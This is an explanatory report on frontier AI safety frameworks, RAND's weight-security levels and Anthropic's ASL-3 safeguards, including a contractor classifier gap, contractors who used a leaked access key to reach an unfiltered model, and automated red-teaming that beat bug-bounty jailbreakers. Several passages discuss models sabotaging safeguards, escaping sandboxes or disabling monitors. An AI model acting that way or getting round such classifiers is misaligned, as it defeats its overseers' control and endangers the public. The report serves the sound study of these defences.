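# How AI developers match safeguards to the harm an agent could do, and when AI research ability brings an agent under a frontier safety framework

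## What a frontier safety framework is and how it sorts deployments

A frontier safety framework is a policy in which an AI developer sets out which abilities of its most advanced models would be dangerous, how it will test for them, and what protections it will put in place once a model has them. Anthropic calls its policy the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI has the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind has the Frontier Safety Framework. Most such policies cover catastrophes and leave everyday faults, such as wrong answers, to other policies. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines "severe harm" as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars.

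Two of the developer's main decisions in such a policy are which attackers a given product must withstand and when a model's skill at AI research calls for stronger protection.

### Models, agents and deployments

A model is a computer program whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from hand-written rules. Training produces a very large set of numbers, the model weights, and anyone with a copy of them can run the model. An agent is a model inside software that lets it take many steps towards a goal, using tools to read files and run commands, and choosing each step after looking at the results so far. A deployment is any arrangement for using a model, including the public release of a chatbot and the use of an unreleased model by the developer's own engineers (internal deployment).

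"Harm envelope" is an informal term for the worst harm a deployment could plausibly cause, given the model's capabilities, its tools and permissions, and who can reach it. OpenAI's framework includes this idea but doesn't use the phrase.

Suppose a small firm's cloud computing bill doubled last month. An employee pastes the invoice into a chat window and asks why, and the model suggests that someone left a group of test servers running. If the suggestion is wrong, nothing happens unless the employee acts on it. Now suppose the firm gives the same model an administrator's credentials for its cloud account and tells it to bring the bill down. The agent can find the test servers and shut them off, but the same permissions also let it delete the customer database, copy it to an outsider or rent a thousand more machines. A stranger might get it to do these things by hiding instructions in a file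 it reads.

The firm can limit what the agent can do without changing the model, for example by giving it a credential that only reads billing records or by requiring a person to approve every deletion. OpenAI's listed safeguards include limits on an agent's credentials, internet access, file system access and what it can carry over from one session to the next. OpenAI may also reassess an existing model when its conditions of use change, for instance when OpenAI lets customers train the model further or publishes the weights. The policy also covers agents that only OpenAI's staff use, if they substantially push the limits of capability.

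However, a chat assistant can sometimes enable serious harm even without tools. If the model knows enough to walk a novice through making a dangerous pathogen, the novice needs only its text.

### Three routes to severe harm

Severe harm can come about because someone misuses the service, because someone steals the weights, or because the model itself takes harmful action.

Anyone with an account can try to misuse a model. OpenAI's examples are professional hackers who use a model to scale up their attacks and terrorists who use one to troubleshoot their work on a biological weapon. The developer can train the model to refuse such requests and to resist jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around those refusals. It can also use other models to detect and block dangerous exchanges, ban the accounts responsible, vet its customers, and limit the strongest capabilities to those it trusts.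 OpenAI wants evidence for each safeguard, such as how much effort a hired attacker needs to find a jailbreak or how many new accounts a tester can open before anyone notices.

A thief who copies the weights escapes the monitoring and vetting, and can retrain the model until it stops refusing requests. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the American research organisation RAND, explained that the thief avoids the high cost of training and can run the model cheaply. Reported training costs were $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while RAND put the cost of running a model at under half a cent per thousand tokens, or roughly 750 words. The defence against theft is ordinary security: encryption, few people with access, separate networks, constant logging, and hired testers who try to break in.

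The third danger is a misaligned model, one that pursues ends its developer did not intend. An outsider may also subvert an otherwise well-behaved model. The developer can argue that the model lacks the ability to cause the harm alone, or that training has made it reliably follow instructions and avoid damage. The developer can also have a second model monitor the agent's actions, require human approval for risky ones, and keep the agent in a sandbox, a closed environment with few permissions. Which safeguards matter most depends on the stage. OpenAI writes in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it relies on sandboxes and monitoring during training, when it is least sure of the model's alignment, and more on alignment and system-level controls as the model gains access to the world. It no longer trusts sandboxing alone to contain its most capable models.

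Safeguards against one route to harm are often useless against another. Encrypting a model's weights helps prevent theft, for example, but preventing misuse by paying customers takes other safeguards, such as filters on their requests. One route can also lead to another. A model that is good at hacking might break out of its sandbox or disable its monitors, and OpenAI warns that the company could then lose the ability to track every other risk.

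### From threat model to decision

The companies use different terms but reason in much the same order. OpenAI's treatment of biological weapons is a useful example.

A frontier safety framework starts with a threat model, which describes how an AI capability could lead to a catastrophe. For example, a person with basic technical training wants to make a known biological weapon but lacks the skill, the model supplies it, and attacks become more frequent. OpenAI tracks an area of capability closely only if the risk meets five criteria. The harm must be plausible, measurable, severe, new (nobody could have caused it in the same way with the tools of 2021), and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework in 2025 because it judged that those risks did not meet these criteria.

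The company then sets a capability threshold, the level of ability at which stronger safeguards are required. OpenAI sets two for each area, "High" for a large increase in an existing danger and "Critical" for an unprecedented one. In biology, a model reaches High when it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered. It reaches Critical when it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or when it can complete the whole production cycle without human intervention if connected to laboratory equipment.

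OpenAI then runs automated tests on every model the policy covers, having decided in advance which scores would suggest that a model has reached a threshold. The biology tests cover five stages, from the initial idea to the release of the biological agent. OpenAI can check the results with slower studies, such as laboratory trials or probing by outside experts. To estimate what a determined adversary could get out of the model, OpenAI tests a version that rarely refuses and gives it the best supporting software available. It still treats the result as a lower bound on what the model can do, because people keep finding better ways to use a model after its release.

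OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group weighs all the evidence, not just a score, and the company may act before it is sure what level a model has reached. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI paused some work on its model Astra in August 2026 because it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, though it had not classified the model as Critical.

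Staff list the ways the harm could occur in the deployment they propose, match a safeguard to each, and choose how to test that safeguard and what result would be good enough. They also estimate the remaining risk. The advisory group can then recommend deployment, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards inadequate. The chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision and can act without the group. A board committee can review that decision, and the board can reverse it. Safeguards must be ready before release for a High model and during development for a Critical one.

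OpenAI has a good deal of discretion because its safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and no number defines "sufficiently". It has also reserved the right to lower its requirements if a competitor releases an equally dangerous system without comparable safeguards. It would have to announce the change, judge that the change does not meaningfully raise the overall risk, and stay more protective than the competitor.

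### RAND's ladder of attackers

How much security the weights need depends on who might try to steal them. RAND consulted more than 30 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and sorted attacks into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5. The classes describe operations, not people, because a skilled group may run a cheap, untargeted sweep one week and a serious campaign the next. For each class there is a security level, SL1 to SL5, that should stop it. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, reproduce the definitions, with these limits:

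| Class | People and skill | Time | Budget for the operation | Head start | Typical attackers | Matching level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited professional experience in security | Several days | Up to $1,000 | None | Hobbyists; untargeted mass attacks | SL1 |
| OC2 | One broadly capable security professional | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure | Individual professional hackers | SL2 |
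| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure; for an insider, access to sensitive systems | Crime syndicates, well-resourced terrorists, industrial spies, disgruntled staff | SL3 |
| OC4 | 100 people from several professions, including human intelligence | One year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure and the resources of a state | Leading state-sponsored groups and many foreign intelligence agencies | SL4 |
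| OC5 | 1,000 people, years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades | The few highest-priority operations of the most capable states | SL5 |

The budget grows tenfold from OC1 to OC2, a hundredfold to OC3, tenfold to OC4 and a hundredfold again to OC5. OC3 includes both crime syndicates and disgruntled researchers, though a researcher has far less money and far better access. RAND grouped the two because defending against either takes a similar level of investment. As a result, SL2 does not cover insiders at all, although RAND counted them among the biggest risks for a company at that level.

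To decide which defences belong at each level, RAND's team collected 38 methods of attack, from exploiting unpatched software to bribery and armed break-in, and asked experts how feasible each was for each class of attacker. A defence normally first appears at the lowest level whose attackers could realistically use the method it blocks. SL1 means using modern commercial security products sensibly, and SL2 means applying industry best practice without gaps. At SL3 the company lets fewer people access the weights, and only through software that makes copying hard. SL4 adds hardware limits on how fast data can leave. At SL5 the company keeps all weights except those in production use on a network with no outside connection. The number of independent layers of defence rises from two at SL3 to four at SL4 and eight at SL5.

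RAND is less confident about the higher security levels. A system at SL4 "can likely thwart" most standard state operations, but one at SL5 only "could plausibly be claimed to" thwart most of the top-priority ones, and RAND wrote in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5. Sella Nevo, the report's lead author, later called for a national effort by the United States to reach it in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would already stop everyone, and others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. A claim to have reached SL4 is therefore much harder to check than a claim to have reached SL2.

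The ladder also doesn't specify which level a given model needs. A frontier safety framework sets that level by pairing a capability with the class of attacker that must not get hold of it.

### What autonomy in AI research means

Machine learning research, the work of building and improving models, includes tasks of very different difficulty. In some, the agent only runs an experiment that a researcher has fully planned. For example, a researcher who suspects that a model learns better if it is trained on the hardest examples last might plan two training runs and a comparison of their results, then leave the agent to edit the code, start the runs, fix a crash and report the scores.

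She may instead give the agent only the question. The agent then has to design the comparison, notice that one of the runs accidentally had more data, repeat it, and judge whether the effect is real. At a higher level of autonomy, the company sets an aim, such as making the next model cheaper to train, and the agent directs the research programme. It decides whether the order of the examples is worth studying, divides the computing budget among twenty ideas, abandons the ones that fail, and assigns work to other agents. From one case to the next, people hand over more of the decisions and the agent works longer before anyone checks.

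Tests are better at measuring the lower levels of AI research ability. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, points to two public sets of tasks, MLE-bench and RE-Bench, which measure how well agents do machine learning engineering. It is harder to test whether an agent chooses good research questions, because it may take months to find out whether a question was good. The companies' thresholds range from OpenAI's, which is equivalent to giving each of its researchers a capable research engineer as an assistant, to Google's, which is the ability to replace any of its teams of AI researchers.

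### Is research ability a danger in itself?

The main argument for an AI research threshold is that automated research could speed up AI progress until safeguards fall behind. Suppose a company needs three months to test a new model and build safeguards for it, and progress that used to take a year starts to take ten weeks. The safeguards for one model would then arrive after its successor. OpenAI worries that risks could emerge faster than its oversight practices can identify and contain them. Better methods have already made AI development much more efficient without automated researchers. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance in language models halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023.

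Theft also becomes more serious when a model can do research, because the thief can put as many copies to work as the available chips can run, and can have them build further models with no safeguards. According to METR, Google DeepMind's framework cites the unsafe spread of other powerful models as a reason for concern. A thief without large data centres would advance slowly, though, since experiments need computing power as well as researchers. A research-capable model also generates know-how, which is harder to protect than weights because a rival can pick it up from a conversation or a glance at a screen.

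Another worry is that if agents write the code, run the experiments and summarise the results, staff will mostly see summaries rather than the work itself. OpenAI studies, but does not yet fully track, the ability of a model to sabotage safeguards over time, for example by planting weaknesses in their code. An agent that did much of the research would have many chances to do this, and few people would be reading the code closely enough to notice.

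One objection to a threshold for AI research is that faster research doesn't itself harm anyone. Pathogens and attacks on power grids might kill people, but the frameworks already have thresholds for biology and cyberattack. Meta's framework comes close to this position. According to METR, Meta does not list automated AI research as a threat and treats it as an enabling capability, which evaluators must consider when they assess how dangerous a model could become in other respects. Amazon does have an AI research threshold, but justifies it largely by the weapons and hacking abilities that faster research might bring.

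The objection is right about where the injuries come from. But thresholds for biology and cyberattack protect people only if the developer finds out in time that a model has crossed them and has the safeguards ready, and fast research leaves less time for both. The objection also leaves out loss of control, which could follow from automated research without anyone building a weapon. So a separate threshold seems justified as an early warning. The argument for it supports tighter security and closer oversight of the agents inside the company much more than it supports refusing customers' questions about machine learning. It also rests on reasoning about what acceleration would do, because nobody in this debate can yet point to a catastrophe that acceleration caused.

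### How the frameworks spread

METR introduced the idea of such policies in 2023. Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy on 18 September of that year, and OpenAI followed with a trial version of its Preparedness Framework on 18 December. In May 2024, at a government summit on AI in Seoul, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments and agreed to publish policies of this kind. Four more companies joined later.

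By December 2025 METR could compare twelve frameworks, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. All twelve include measures to prevent misuse of deployed models, and eleven cover the security of model weights. Nine set capability thresholds, and eight name conditions under which the company would halt development. Six treat the automation of AI research as a separate threat. According to METR's index of published frameworks, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, six signatories of the Seoul commitments still had none, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI. California's Senate Bill 53 and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI also include requirements to define thresholds or tiers of risk.

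*Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve developers' frameworks and found many commitments too vague for an outsider to predict what the company would do or to check afterwards whether it had kept them. A company that adopted every leading practice found among its peers would score 54 percent, three times the median. The frameworks also keep changing. In August 2026, OpenAI said it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework because its models were approaching or crossing thresholds first outlined in that document, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

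## Claude Opus 4: which attackers Anthropic's safeguards had to stop

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards than any of its earlier models had. Anthropic's tests had not established whether the model could give dangerous help to someone building a chemical or biological weapon, and under the company's policy that uncertainty was enough to require the stronger safeguards.

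Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) sorts safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Each level has a Deployment Standard to guard against people who misuse the model through the service, and a Security Standard to guard against people who try to steal the weights. Until Opus 4, every Anthropic model ran under ASL-2, whose security measures should stop most opportunistic attackers.

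The step up to ASL-3 depended on Anthropic's CBRN-3 capability threshold, which covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model reaches it if it can significantly help people with a basic technical education, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such a weapon and use it. Anthropic imagines an attacker who has funding and up to a year, but starts with no specialist knowledge. It compares what this person could achieve with full access to the model to what they could achieve with the online resources available in 2023.

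### Acting on a failure to rule out

To keep a model at ASL-2, Anthropic had to make a case that the model was safely below the threshold. It had to map the most likely routes to catastrophe and run tests that gave strong evidence the model lacked the necessary skills. It had to show that researchers with a realistic attacker's resources could not get useful results even from a version without safety training. It also had to forecast whether better training or prompting would change the results before the next round of tests. If it couldn't make this case, it had to act as though the model had crossed the threshold. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, made the decision.

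Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that the previous model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was far enough below the CBRN-3 threshold for ASL-2 protections but had improved on tasks related to biological weapons. Anthropic therefore decided to prepare ASL-3 protections for its next frontier model, whether or not that model turned out to need them. Opus 4 then did clearly better than 3.7 Sonnet, including on tasks about acquiring viruses, and some outside testers reported that it performed qualitatively differently from any model they had tried. Claude Sonnet 4 improved much less and did not come near the threshold. Anthropic was still studying Opus 4 when it released the model under ASL-3, and kept open the option of moving it to ASL-2.

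The rule puts the burden of proof on the claim that a model is safe. This makes sense because Anthropic found that determining a model's status takes longer as the model approaches a threshold, and a company that waited for proof of danger would be selling the model in the meantime. Unnecessary safeguards are also a much less serious mistake than missing ones. If Opus 4 didn't need ASL-3, Anthropic used some extra computing power and blocked some legitimate biology questions, whereas wrongly staying at ASL-2 might have let a novice get real help with a weapon.

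After moving Opus 4 to ASL-3, Anthropic had to meet the same burden one level up, by showing that the model was well below CBRN-4, the next weapons threshold. It concluded that ASL-4 was unnecessary. But Anthropic decides for itself whether its evidence is good enough, so the rule is only as strict as Anthropic makes it. The rule also lets a company go for a long time without telling the public whether a model has crossed a threshold. The policy allows for "a substantial period" in which a model is not demonstrably close to the threshold but Anthropic still can't rule out the risk.

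### People who misuse the service

The Deployment Standard covers misuse by people with accounts. It required Anthropic to show that attackers with realistic access and resources were highly unlikely to be able to consistently extract information that greatly increased their ability to cause a catastrophe. For Opus 4, the most important attacker was the one described in the CBRN-3 threshold, a person with some scientific education who wants a weapon but lacks the expertise to make it. This person needs the model to keep answering their questions, which doesn't require breaking into a computer system.

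Anthropic asked biosecurity specialists from the consulting firm Deloitte, the non-profit SecureBio and elsewhere how such a project would go. They described processes that require a lot of knowledge and skill, often fail, and frequently have at least one step where people get stuck. Anthropic concluded that a model would add to the danger mainly by helping over a long period and through repeated exchanges. It therefore did not design the new safeguards to block single, widely available facts, such as the chemical formula of sarin, though the safeguards often block these too.

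Anthropic's safeguards mainly targeted universal jailbreaks, which are prompting strategies that reliably get past all of a system's defences. In Anthropic's view, a single forbidden answer helps an attacker little, but a universal jailbreak lets them come back for more help after every failed experiment. Anthropic was also less concerned about jailbreaks that make the model much less capable, because a degraded model is unlikely to help anyone build a weapon.

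The main defence is a set of classifiers, separate language models that monitor the exchange as it happens and block dangerous content. To train them, Anthropic described prohibited uses, clearly permissible uses, and uses that might be legitimate but could also help an attacker, then had a model generate training examples of each. At launch the classifiers covered only biological weapons, although the threshold also included chemical, radiological and nuclear ones. Anthropic could exempt vetted organisations from some of the blocking.

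Slower monitoring systems search past traffic for anything the classifiers missed. Anthropic also runs a bug bounty, which pays outsiders who find and report universal jailbreaks, and hires firms to watch public forums and black markets for jailbreaks. Once it learns of a jailbreak, it generates many variations and trains a classifier to recognise them, aiming to fix the vulnerability within days or weeks.

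This reasoning is weakest in assuming that dangerous help takes many conversations. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, agrees that sustained help is probably worse than a single answer, but argues that one exchange might still matter a great deal. If a project has only a few steps where people get stuck, a group that has solved all but one of them needs help only once. Anthropic's approach therefore protects better against the novice in CBRN-3, who will probably get stuck many times, than against a more skilled group stuck on one step.

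### People who steal the weights

The Security Standard deals with different attackers, who use different methods. A group of professional hackers might be able to steal a model and have no interest in biology, while the biology graduate with a grudge probably couldn't get access to the weights. The policy requires Anthropic to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts" and lists the attackers this covers.

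| Attackers | Covered by the ASL-3 Security Standard | Excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Groups outside government | Hacktivists, criminal hackers, organised cybercrime, terrorists and corporate espionage teams | About ten groups with state-level resources or backing that can build new attacks from software flaws nobody has yet found |
| States | Programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques | Programmes that specifically target Anthropic, for example with a new kind of attack or through an employee |
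| Employees | Staff with no access to the systems that process the weights | Staff who have lasting access to those systems or can request temporary access, and staff whom a state has compromised |

Anthropic did not require its safeguards to stop the most capable states and hacking groups, because it expected further testing to confirm that the model would not meaningfully increase their ability to do harm. A state that already has a weapons programme gains little from a model that brings a science graduate up to a basic level. The exclusion therefore depends on the ASL-4 assessment, since a model that could help a state programme would need a higher level of security and the exclusion would no longer apply.

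ASL-3 security is close to SL3 on RAND's scale. The largest difference is that SL3 covers attacks by insiders who already have access to sensitive systems, while ASL-3 does not.

To meet the standard, Anthropic limited how fast data can leave its networks, controlled which software can run on staff computers, and required two people to approve sensitive actions. It expected the standard to require roughly 5 to 10 percent of its employees to work on security or closely related matters. Some of these measures also hinder attackers the standard doesn't cover. For example, a limit on outgoing data slows a thief working for a state as much as one working for a gang, though Anthropic doesn't claim it can stop thieves working for states.

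### The amendment of 14 May 2025

Anthropic reduced the range of employees its safeguards had to stop just as the standard came into use. The previous version of its policy excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Version 2.2, which took effect on 14 May 2025, excluded every state-compromised insider and every sophisticated one. In its log of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) describes this as a minor revision to a footnote.

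The change is larger than the word "sophisticated" suggests, because Anthropic defines a sophisticated insider by access, not skill. An engineer of ordinary ability who can request an hour on a system that processes the weights counts as sophisticated, so the standard doesn't require protection against that engineer. Anthropic said it would still work on protections against such people as it prepared for higher levels of security.

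Anthropic relaxed the security standard in the same month it released Opus 4, the first model it deployed under ASL-3, and that timing is hard to defend as good practice. If Anthropic had fallen short of the standard, its policy would have required it to pause training of equally capable models and to find equally strong interim measures or, failing that, delete the weights. This gave it a strong reason to conclude that the standard was too strict. In his 2026 commentary on later changes to Anthropic's thresholds, thezvi argues that companies should honour a threshold even when they have come to think a particular case shouldn't count, and that rewriting a rule in response to a pending event should require much stronger grounds than it does now. His argument applies equally to this change.

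Anthropic followed its procedure for changes, which requires board approval and a public log, and gave its reasons in the log. It argued that the danger behind CBRN-3 comes from large numbers of people gaining access to a model without safeguards. It said a universal jailbreak is more likely than theft to give them that access, and that only a relatively small number of employees might be able to steal the weights. It added that its concerns about automated AI research at the ASL-3 stage mostly involve a model sabotaging the company from within, which doesn't depend on theft.

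This is a reasonable argument about likelihood, but it leaves out what an insider could do after the theft. An employee who posted the weights online would give everyone with enough hardware a model that Anthropic could not monitor or patch. Anthropic can respond to a jailbreak in days, but it could never recall published weights. So theft might be much rarer than jailbreaks and still account for a good part of the risk. The argument supports putting more effort into stopping jailbreaks than into stopping insiders, but it gives much less support to dropping insiders from the standard.

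### CB-1 and CB-2

Anthropic also identifies the attackers it worries about in its weapons thresholds. In version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, CBRN-3 concerned individuals and groups with basic technical backgrounds, while CBRN-4 concerned moderately resourced state programmes that already employ experts. Anthropic defined CBRN-4 as enabling a team with the skills of newly qualified PhD biologists to come close to what a world-class, state-backed bioweapons team can do.

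Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in February 2026, and the thresholds for chemical and biological weapons are now called CB-1 and CB-2. According to *CB Threat Models*, an outside summary of the Claude Mythos Preview system card, a model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds to make or obtain, and then deploy, chemical or biological weapons "with serious potential for catastrophic damages". CB-1 covers weapons that others have already developed, while CB-2 covers new ones.

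Anthropic changed the wording of CB-2 on 26 May 2026, in version 3.3 of its policy, to "better track the threat model of concern". Previously, a model reached CB-2 if it could "significantly help" the relevant attackers. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), a model must now be able to "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. The relevant attackers are well-resourced teams that want to design something new but lack the few specialists who would know how.

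Anthropic treated Opus 4 as though it had reached CBRN-3, the predecessor of CB-1, and it thinks Claude Mythos Preview has probably crossed CB-1. In its August 2026 risk report, it placed none of its models at CB-2, including an unreleased one somewhat more capable than Claude Mythos 5. It later reached the same conclusion about Claude Mythos 5.1.

The new wording of CB-2 matters for that result. The Next Web reports that Anthropic says its models may give the relevant attackers significant uplift and still not meet the threshold. A model that did would seem to have met the old test of significant help. There is a case for the change, since most useful software helps a weapons team a little, and a threshold that everything crosses isn't useful. But thezvi objects that the new wording considers only one kind of help, replacing rare experts, and ignores others, such as making a team's existing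 experts much faster.

The judgement also rests on evidence that is hard to check from outside. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of the public evidence, found that most of Anthropic's case depended on sessions in which experts and non-experts sought the model's help. In those sessions, the model fell short in strategic judgement, expert-level ideas and well-calibrated technical advice. These may be real weaknesses, but people have to assess them by hand, and a reader can't rerun the sessions.

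By 2026 Anthropic was also worried about attackers it had set aside in 2025. In *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, Anthropic explains why it launched the model Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. It argues that sophisticated actors know how to disguise dangerous work as ordinary research, and that access to frontier models' raw abilities could speed up several states' weapons programmes.

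When Anthropic set the security for Claude Opus 4's weights in 2025, it excluded targeted attacks by states because the model would not meaningfully help them. If frontier models could now speed up a state's weapons programme, states have more reason to steal one. Yet thezvi reports that the August 2026 risk report still describes ASL-3 protection for the weights, with nation-states out of scope, and he considers this inadequate. Anthropic's reason for the exclusion was sound for a model like Opus 4, but it is much weaker for the models that followed.

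### The classifier gap

When Anthropic decided in 2025 which attackers its safeguards had to stop, it assumed that classifiers would screen the public's use of the model. In August 2026 the company disclosed that the classifiers had not covered one large group of people for eleven months. The Next Web describes this gap in its account of the risk report, and thezvi takes the same main figures from the report.

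Anthropic pays outside firms for contractors who talk to its models and judge the answers, and it uses their feedback to work on the models. The biological weapons classifiers blocked nothing on the platforms these contractors used from May 2025, when the ASL-3 safeguards went live, until April 2026. About 50,000 people had access, the vast majority of whom could hold open-ended conversations, and they had around 133 million exchanges with the models. A setting meant for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the logging, so the traffic never reached reviewers.

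Anthropic had left firms to vet the contractors they hired, and it conceded that many of these firms had no screening able to stop "even CB-1 threat actors". It also thinks an attacker could probably have got a job at one of them, for example as a red-teamer, who tries to make a model misbehave.

To find out whether anyone had taken advantage of the gap, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 read everything the people had typed during those months and flag harmful biological content. The model marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's teams, 378 from red-teaming and 62 from elsewhere. Staff read all 62 and a random sample of 30 red-teaming transcripts. They found a handful of conversations with possible dangerous uses but no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations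 were short.

The review is fairly reassuring about ordinary contractors but less so about the attacker Anthropic described, someone who took a red-teaming job to extract weapons information. That person's transcripts would have looked like red-teaming, and staff read only 30 of the 378 transcripts that did. The review also depends on Sonnet 5 having recognised harmful requests, including those that a careful person had disguised as routine biology.

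Anthropic's 2025 amendment had correctly identified the danger of large numbers of people having access to a model without safeguards, but the company then created a version of that danger by accident. It had prepared for strangers with accounts and for employees near the weights, but not for the contractors. Its policy allowed trusted users fewer safeguards if vetting, monitoring and logging made up for the difference, but in this case the vetting was weak and the logging was off. Anthropic's previous risk report, in February 2026, had not considered these platforms as a source of risk, and the company has since raised its assessment of the February risk from "very low" to "low".

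Anthropic also disclosed that a few contractors had exploited a flaw to get an access key and used models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, they had access to Claude Mythos Preview without the biological classifiers. Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip in April 2026 and contained it within 90 minutes. Separately, finding the classifier gap made Anthropic think it more likely that there are similar problems it doesn't know about. thezvi remarks that someone who claims to have bypassed the classifiers may well have used a model without them, which requires no jailbreak.

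### Automated red-teaming against the bug bounty

The classifier gap concerns traffic that the classifiers never examined. Anthropic has also tested how well the classifiers resist jailbreaks when they are running. In 2025 it was reassured that universal jailbreaks took experts a great deal of effort to find, but a result from October 2026 suggests that automation can remove much of that effort.

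Anthropic aimed to build a red-teaming method that would outperform the hundreds of people in its bug bounty. It explained that it might need to stop attackers more sophisticated than a bounty can simulate, including states with large teams devoted to getting past its safeguards. On 19 October 2026, it announced that it had met this goal, ahead of its January 2027 target.

Anthropic compared the automated system's results with those of human participants in bounties that ran against the biological weapons classifiers between 20 April and 11 September 2026. It paired each of 8 questions from the bounties with each of 3 generations of the classifiers it uses in its products, for a total of 24 pairings. The system's result was better than the best human submission in 23 pairings and tied with it in the other. The system needed 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had run for weeks to months.

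The test was demanding because it set one system against the best human entry in every pairing. But it had only eight questions, and Anthropic designed the system, ran the comparison and judged the result. Anthropic also knows its own classifiers better than an outsider could, which may have helped. It has promised a fuller account.

Anthropic can now find in two days many of the holes in its safeguards that it used to wait months for others to report. This helps the defence, but it also implies that a capable attacker with a similar system could find them about as fast. The attacker would have to run the attempts through Anthropic's service, where the company might detect them and close the accounts. Skilled teams were already good at finding such holes without Anthropic's system. According to thezvi's reading of the August risk report, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that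 tests models, finds new jailbreaks much more effectively than Anthropic's other sources do.

The science graduate Anthropic had in mind for Opus 4 probably couldn't build an automated red-teaming system. But they could buy or copy a jailbreak from someone who had built one, which would give them the same access as a far more skilled attacker until Anthropic noticed. Protection against novices therefore depends less than in 2025 on how hard jailbreaks are to find, and more on how quickly Anthropic detects and closes them. People do attempt biological misuse, which Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) lists among the kinds of malicious activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026.

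## Claude Mythos and GPT-6 Astra: one model under different safeguards

Anthropic applied the same classifiers to nearly all customers of Claude Opus 4, exempting only some vetted organisations. By 2026 both Anthropic and OpenAI had built products around such exemptions. Each company now offers one model with strict safeguards to the public and with looser safeguards to customers it has vetted.

A filter evaluates only the request. A hospital's security engineer who wants to know whether a flaw in the booking system is exploitable may type the same words as someone planning to attack the hospital. Blocking the question may leave the flaw unfixed, but allowing it gives the attacker an answer too. Vetting users gives the developer some evidence of who is asking and why.

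### The limited release of Mythos Preview

Anthropic began with a blunter safeguard, limiting who could use the model. In April 2026 it announced Claude Mythos Preview but gave it only to members of a new initiative, Project Glasswing. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Limits Mythos Model Release in Bid to Stave Off Hacks* (2026), members included Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and Cisco, and Anthropic wanted them to test their own products with the model before anyone could use it to attack those products. Amazon's cloud service also offered the model to approved customers, giving priority to companies that the internet depends on and people who maintain open-source software, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026).

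Mythos Preview was a general-purpose model that was very good at finding security flaws. It had already found thousands of serious ones, including some in every major operating system and web browser. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, the programmer Willison (2026) repeated these claims and agreed with Anthropic that the software industry needed time to prepare.

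The approved list kept out attackers, but also a bank that just wanted help tidying its accounting software. Anthropic said it hoped to offer models this capable to everyone once its safeguards were strong enough.

### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released one model as two products. One of them, Claude Fable 5, is for everyone. Classifiers check its conversations for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using Claude's answers to train a rival model). When a classifier flags a request, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answers it instead and Anthropic tells the user. In early data, this happened in fewer than 5 percent of sessions.

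Claude Mythos 5 is the same model with some of those restrictions lifted. Glasswing partners got it without the cybersecurity restrictions but with the biology and chemistry ones, so someone who stole a security firm's login would still face the filters on questions about biological viruses. Anthropic also planned a programme that would lift the biology and chemistry restrictions for a small number of biology researchers and keep the cybersecurity ones.

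Anthropic wrote in the pair's system card that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, though it judged that the model fell short of the CB-2 weapons threshold. One test that illustrates the concern involved a harmless kind of virus that gene therapies use to carry DNA into cells. Anthropic asked several models to predict how genetic changes would affect the assembly of the virus's outer shell. Its Mythos-class models, which it had not trained for the task, beat specialised protein models. Shell assembly is the simplest trait to predict in such a virus, so predicting it is far from designing a weapon. But a team with trained biologists and a laboratory could do much more with such predictions than a novice could.

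Anthropic kept the split when it released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 in September. According to mythos.one's *How to Use Claude Mythos*, an unofficial guide, customers could get Mythos 5.1 only through Glasswing, a Cyber Verification Program for defenders, or a programme for life scientists that Anthropic runs with the US government. Only American organisations were eligible that month.

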